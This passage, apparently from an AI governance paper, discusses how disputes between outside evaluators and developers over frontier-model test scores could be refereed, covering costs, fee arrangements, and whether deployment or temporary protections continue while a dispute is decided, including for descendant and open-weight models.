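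The cost depends mostly on the number of attempts. If each attempt at a hacking exercise costs $50, ten runs of a hundred exercises cost $50,000 and thirty runs cost $150,000, excluding staff time. This is far less than Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit of a whole company. A test of refusals would usually be much cheaper because the model only has to write short answers. Rebuilding a complicated practice network could cost more than running the model on it.

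Making the loser pay would discourage frivolous disputes, but also good ones, because a university group may not be able to risk a $150,000 bill as easily as a company with billions in revenue. The developer could instead deposit the money when the original evaluation begins and get back whatever isn't used. The referee's fee must not depend on its findings. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for the auditors who check whether developers follow their frameworks. To discourage weak challenges, the evaluator could pay a small fixed fee, refunded if the referee found that the dispute had reasonable grounds.

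### Whether deployment continues

Rules in other areas often keep a restriction in place while someone challenges it. An athlete whose A sample is positive usually faces a provisional suspension, although less serious substances may be treated differently. The suspension ends if the B sample doesn't confirm the result. In *Comprehension Audits*, an audit's constraints remain during an appeal, and a failed audit pauses the release of systems that depend on the work. The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider broke the law. It can order them only before it opens formal proceedings, a limit that Uuk called arbitrary.

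Those restrictions begin with a finding by an official body, an accredited laboratory or an agreed auditor. An outside evaluator's score has less authority and can be wrong. If every disputed score halted sales, a careless or hostile evaluator could do a lot of damage. But if nothing changes until the referee decides, the developer benefits from any delay.

A reasonable compromise is for the developer to act on the more worrying score where precautions cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. In the hacking example, it could turn on the protections its rule requires at 20 while the sequence continues, without withdrawing the model. Some customers would see more refusals for a few weeks. The contract should also set a deadline for the referee, perhaps 20 business days after it receives a working checkpoint and harness. The temporary protections should stay on if the developer misses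 its own deadlines and lapse if the evaluator misses its deadlines.

Stronger measures, such as withdrawing the model, require stronger evidence. Withdrawal could harm hospitals or businesses that rely on the model, so it makes sense only if the disputed result points to severe harm and the temporary protections wouldn't prevent it. In that case, the evaluator should go straight to a regulator.

A dispute over a preserved checkpoint can still matter for deployment after that checkpoint is no longer on sale. Its descendants may still be in use, and the developer may have relied on the old result to justify releasing them. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order also covers fine-tuned, quantized and merged versions of the model unless the order excludes them. A private contract could extend the temporary protections to any descendant whose safety case relies on the disputed result, until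 the developer has tested that version separately.

Open-weight models leave much less room for compromise. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't turn on new protections in their copies or take the files back. If a dispute begins before release, the only effective precaution is to delay release until the referee has finished. After release, the developer can still warn users, stop distributing the file, and use the referee's result when deciding whether to publish the next model's weights.
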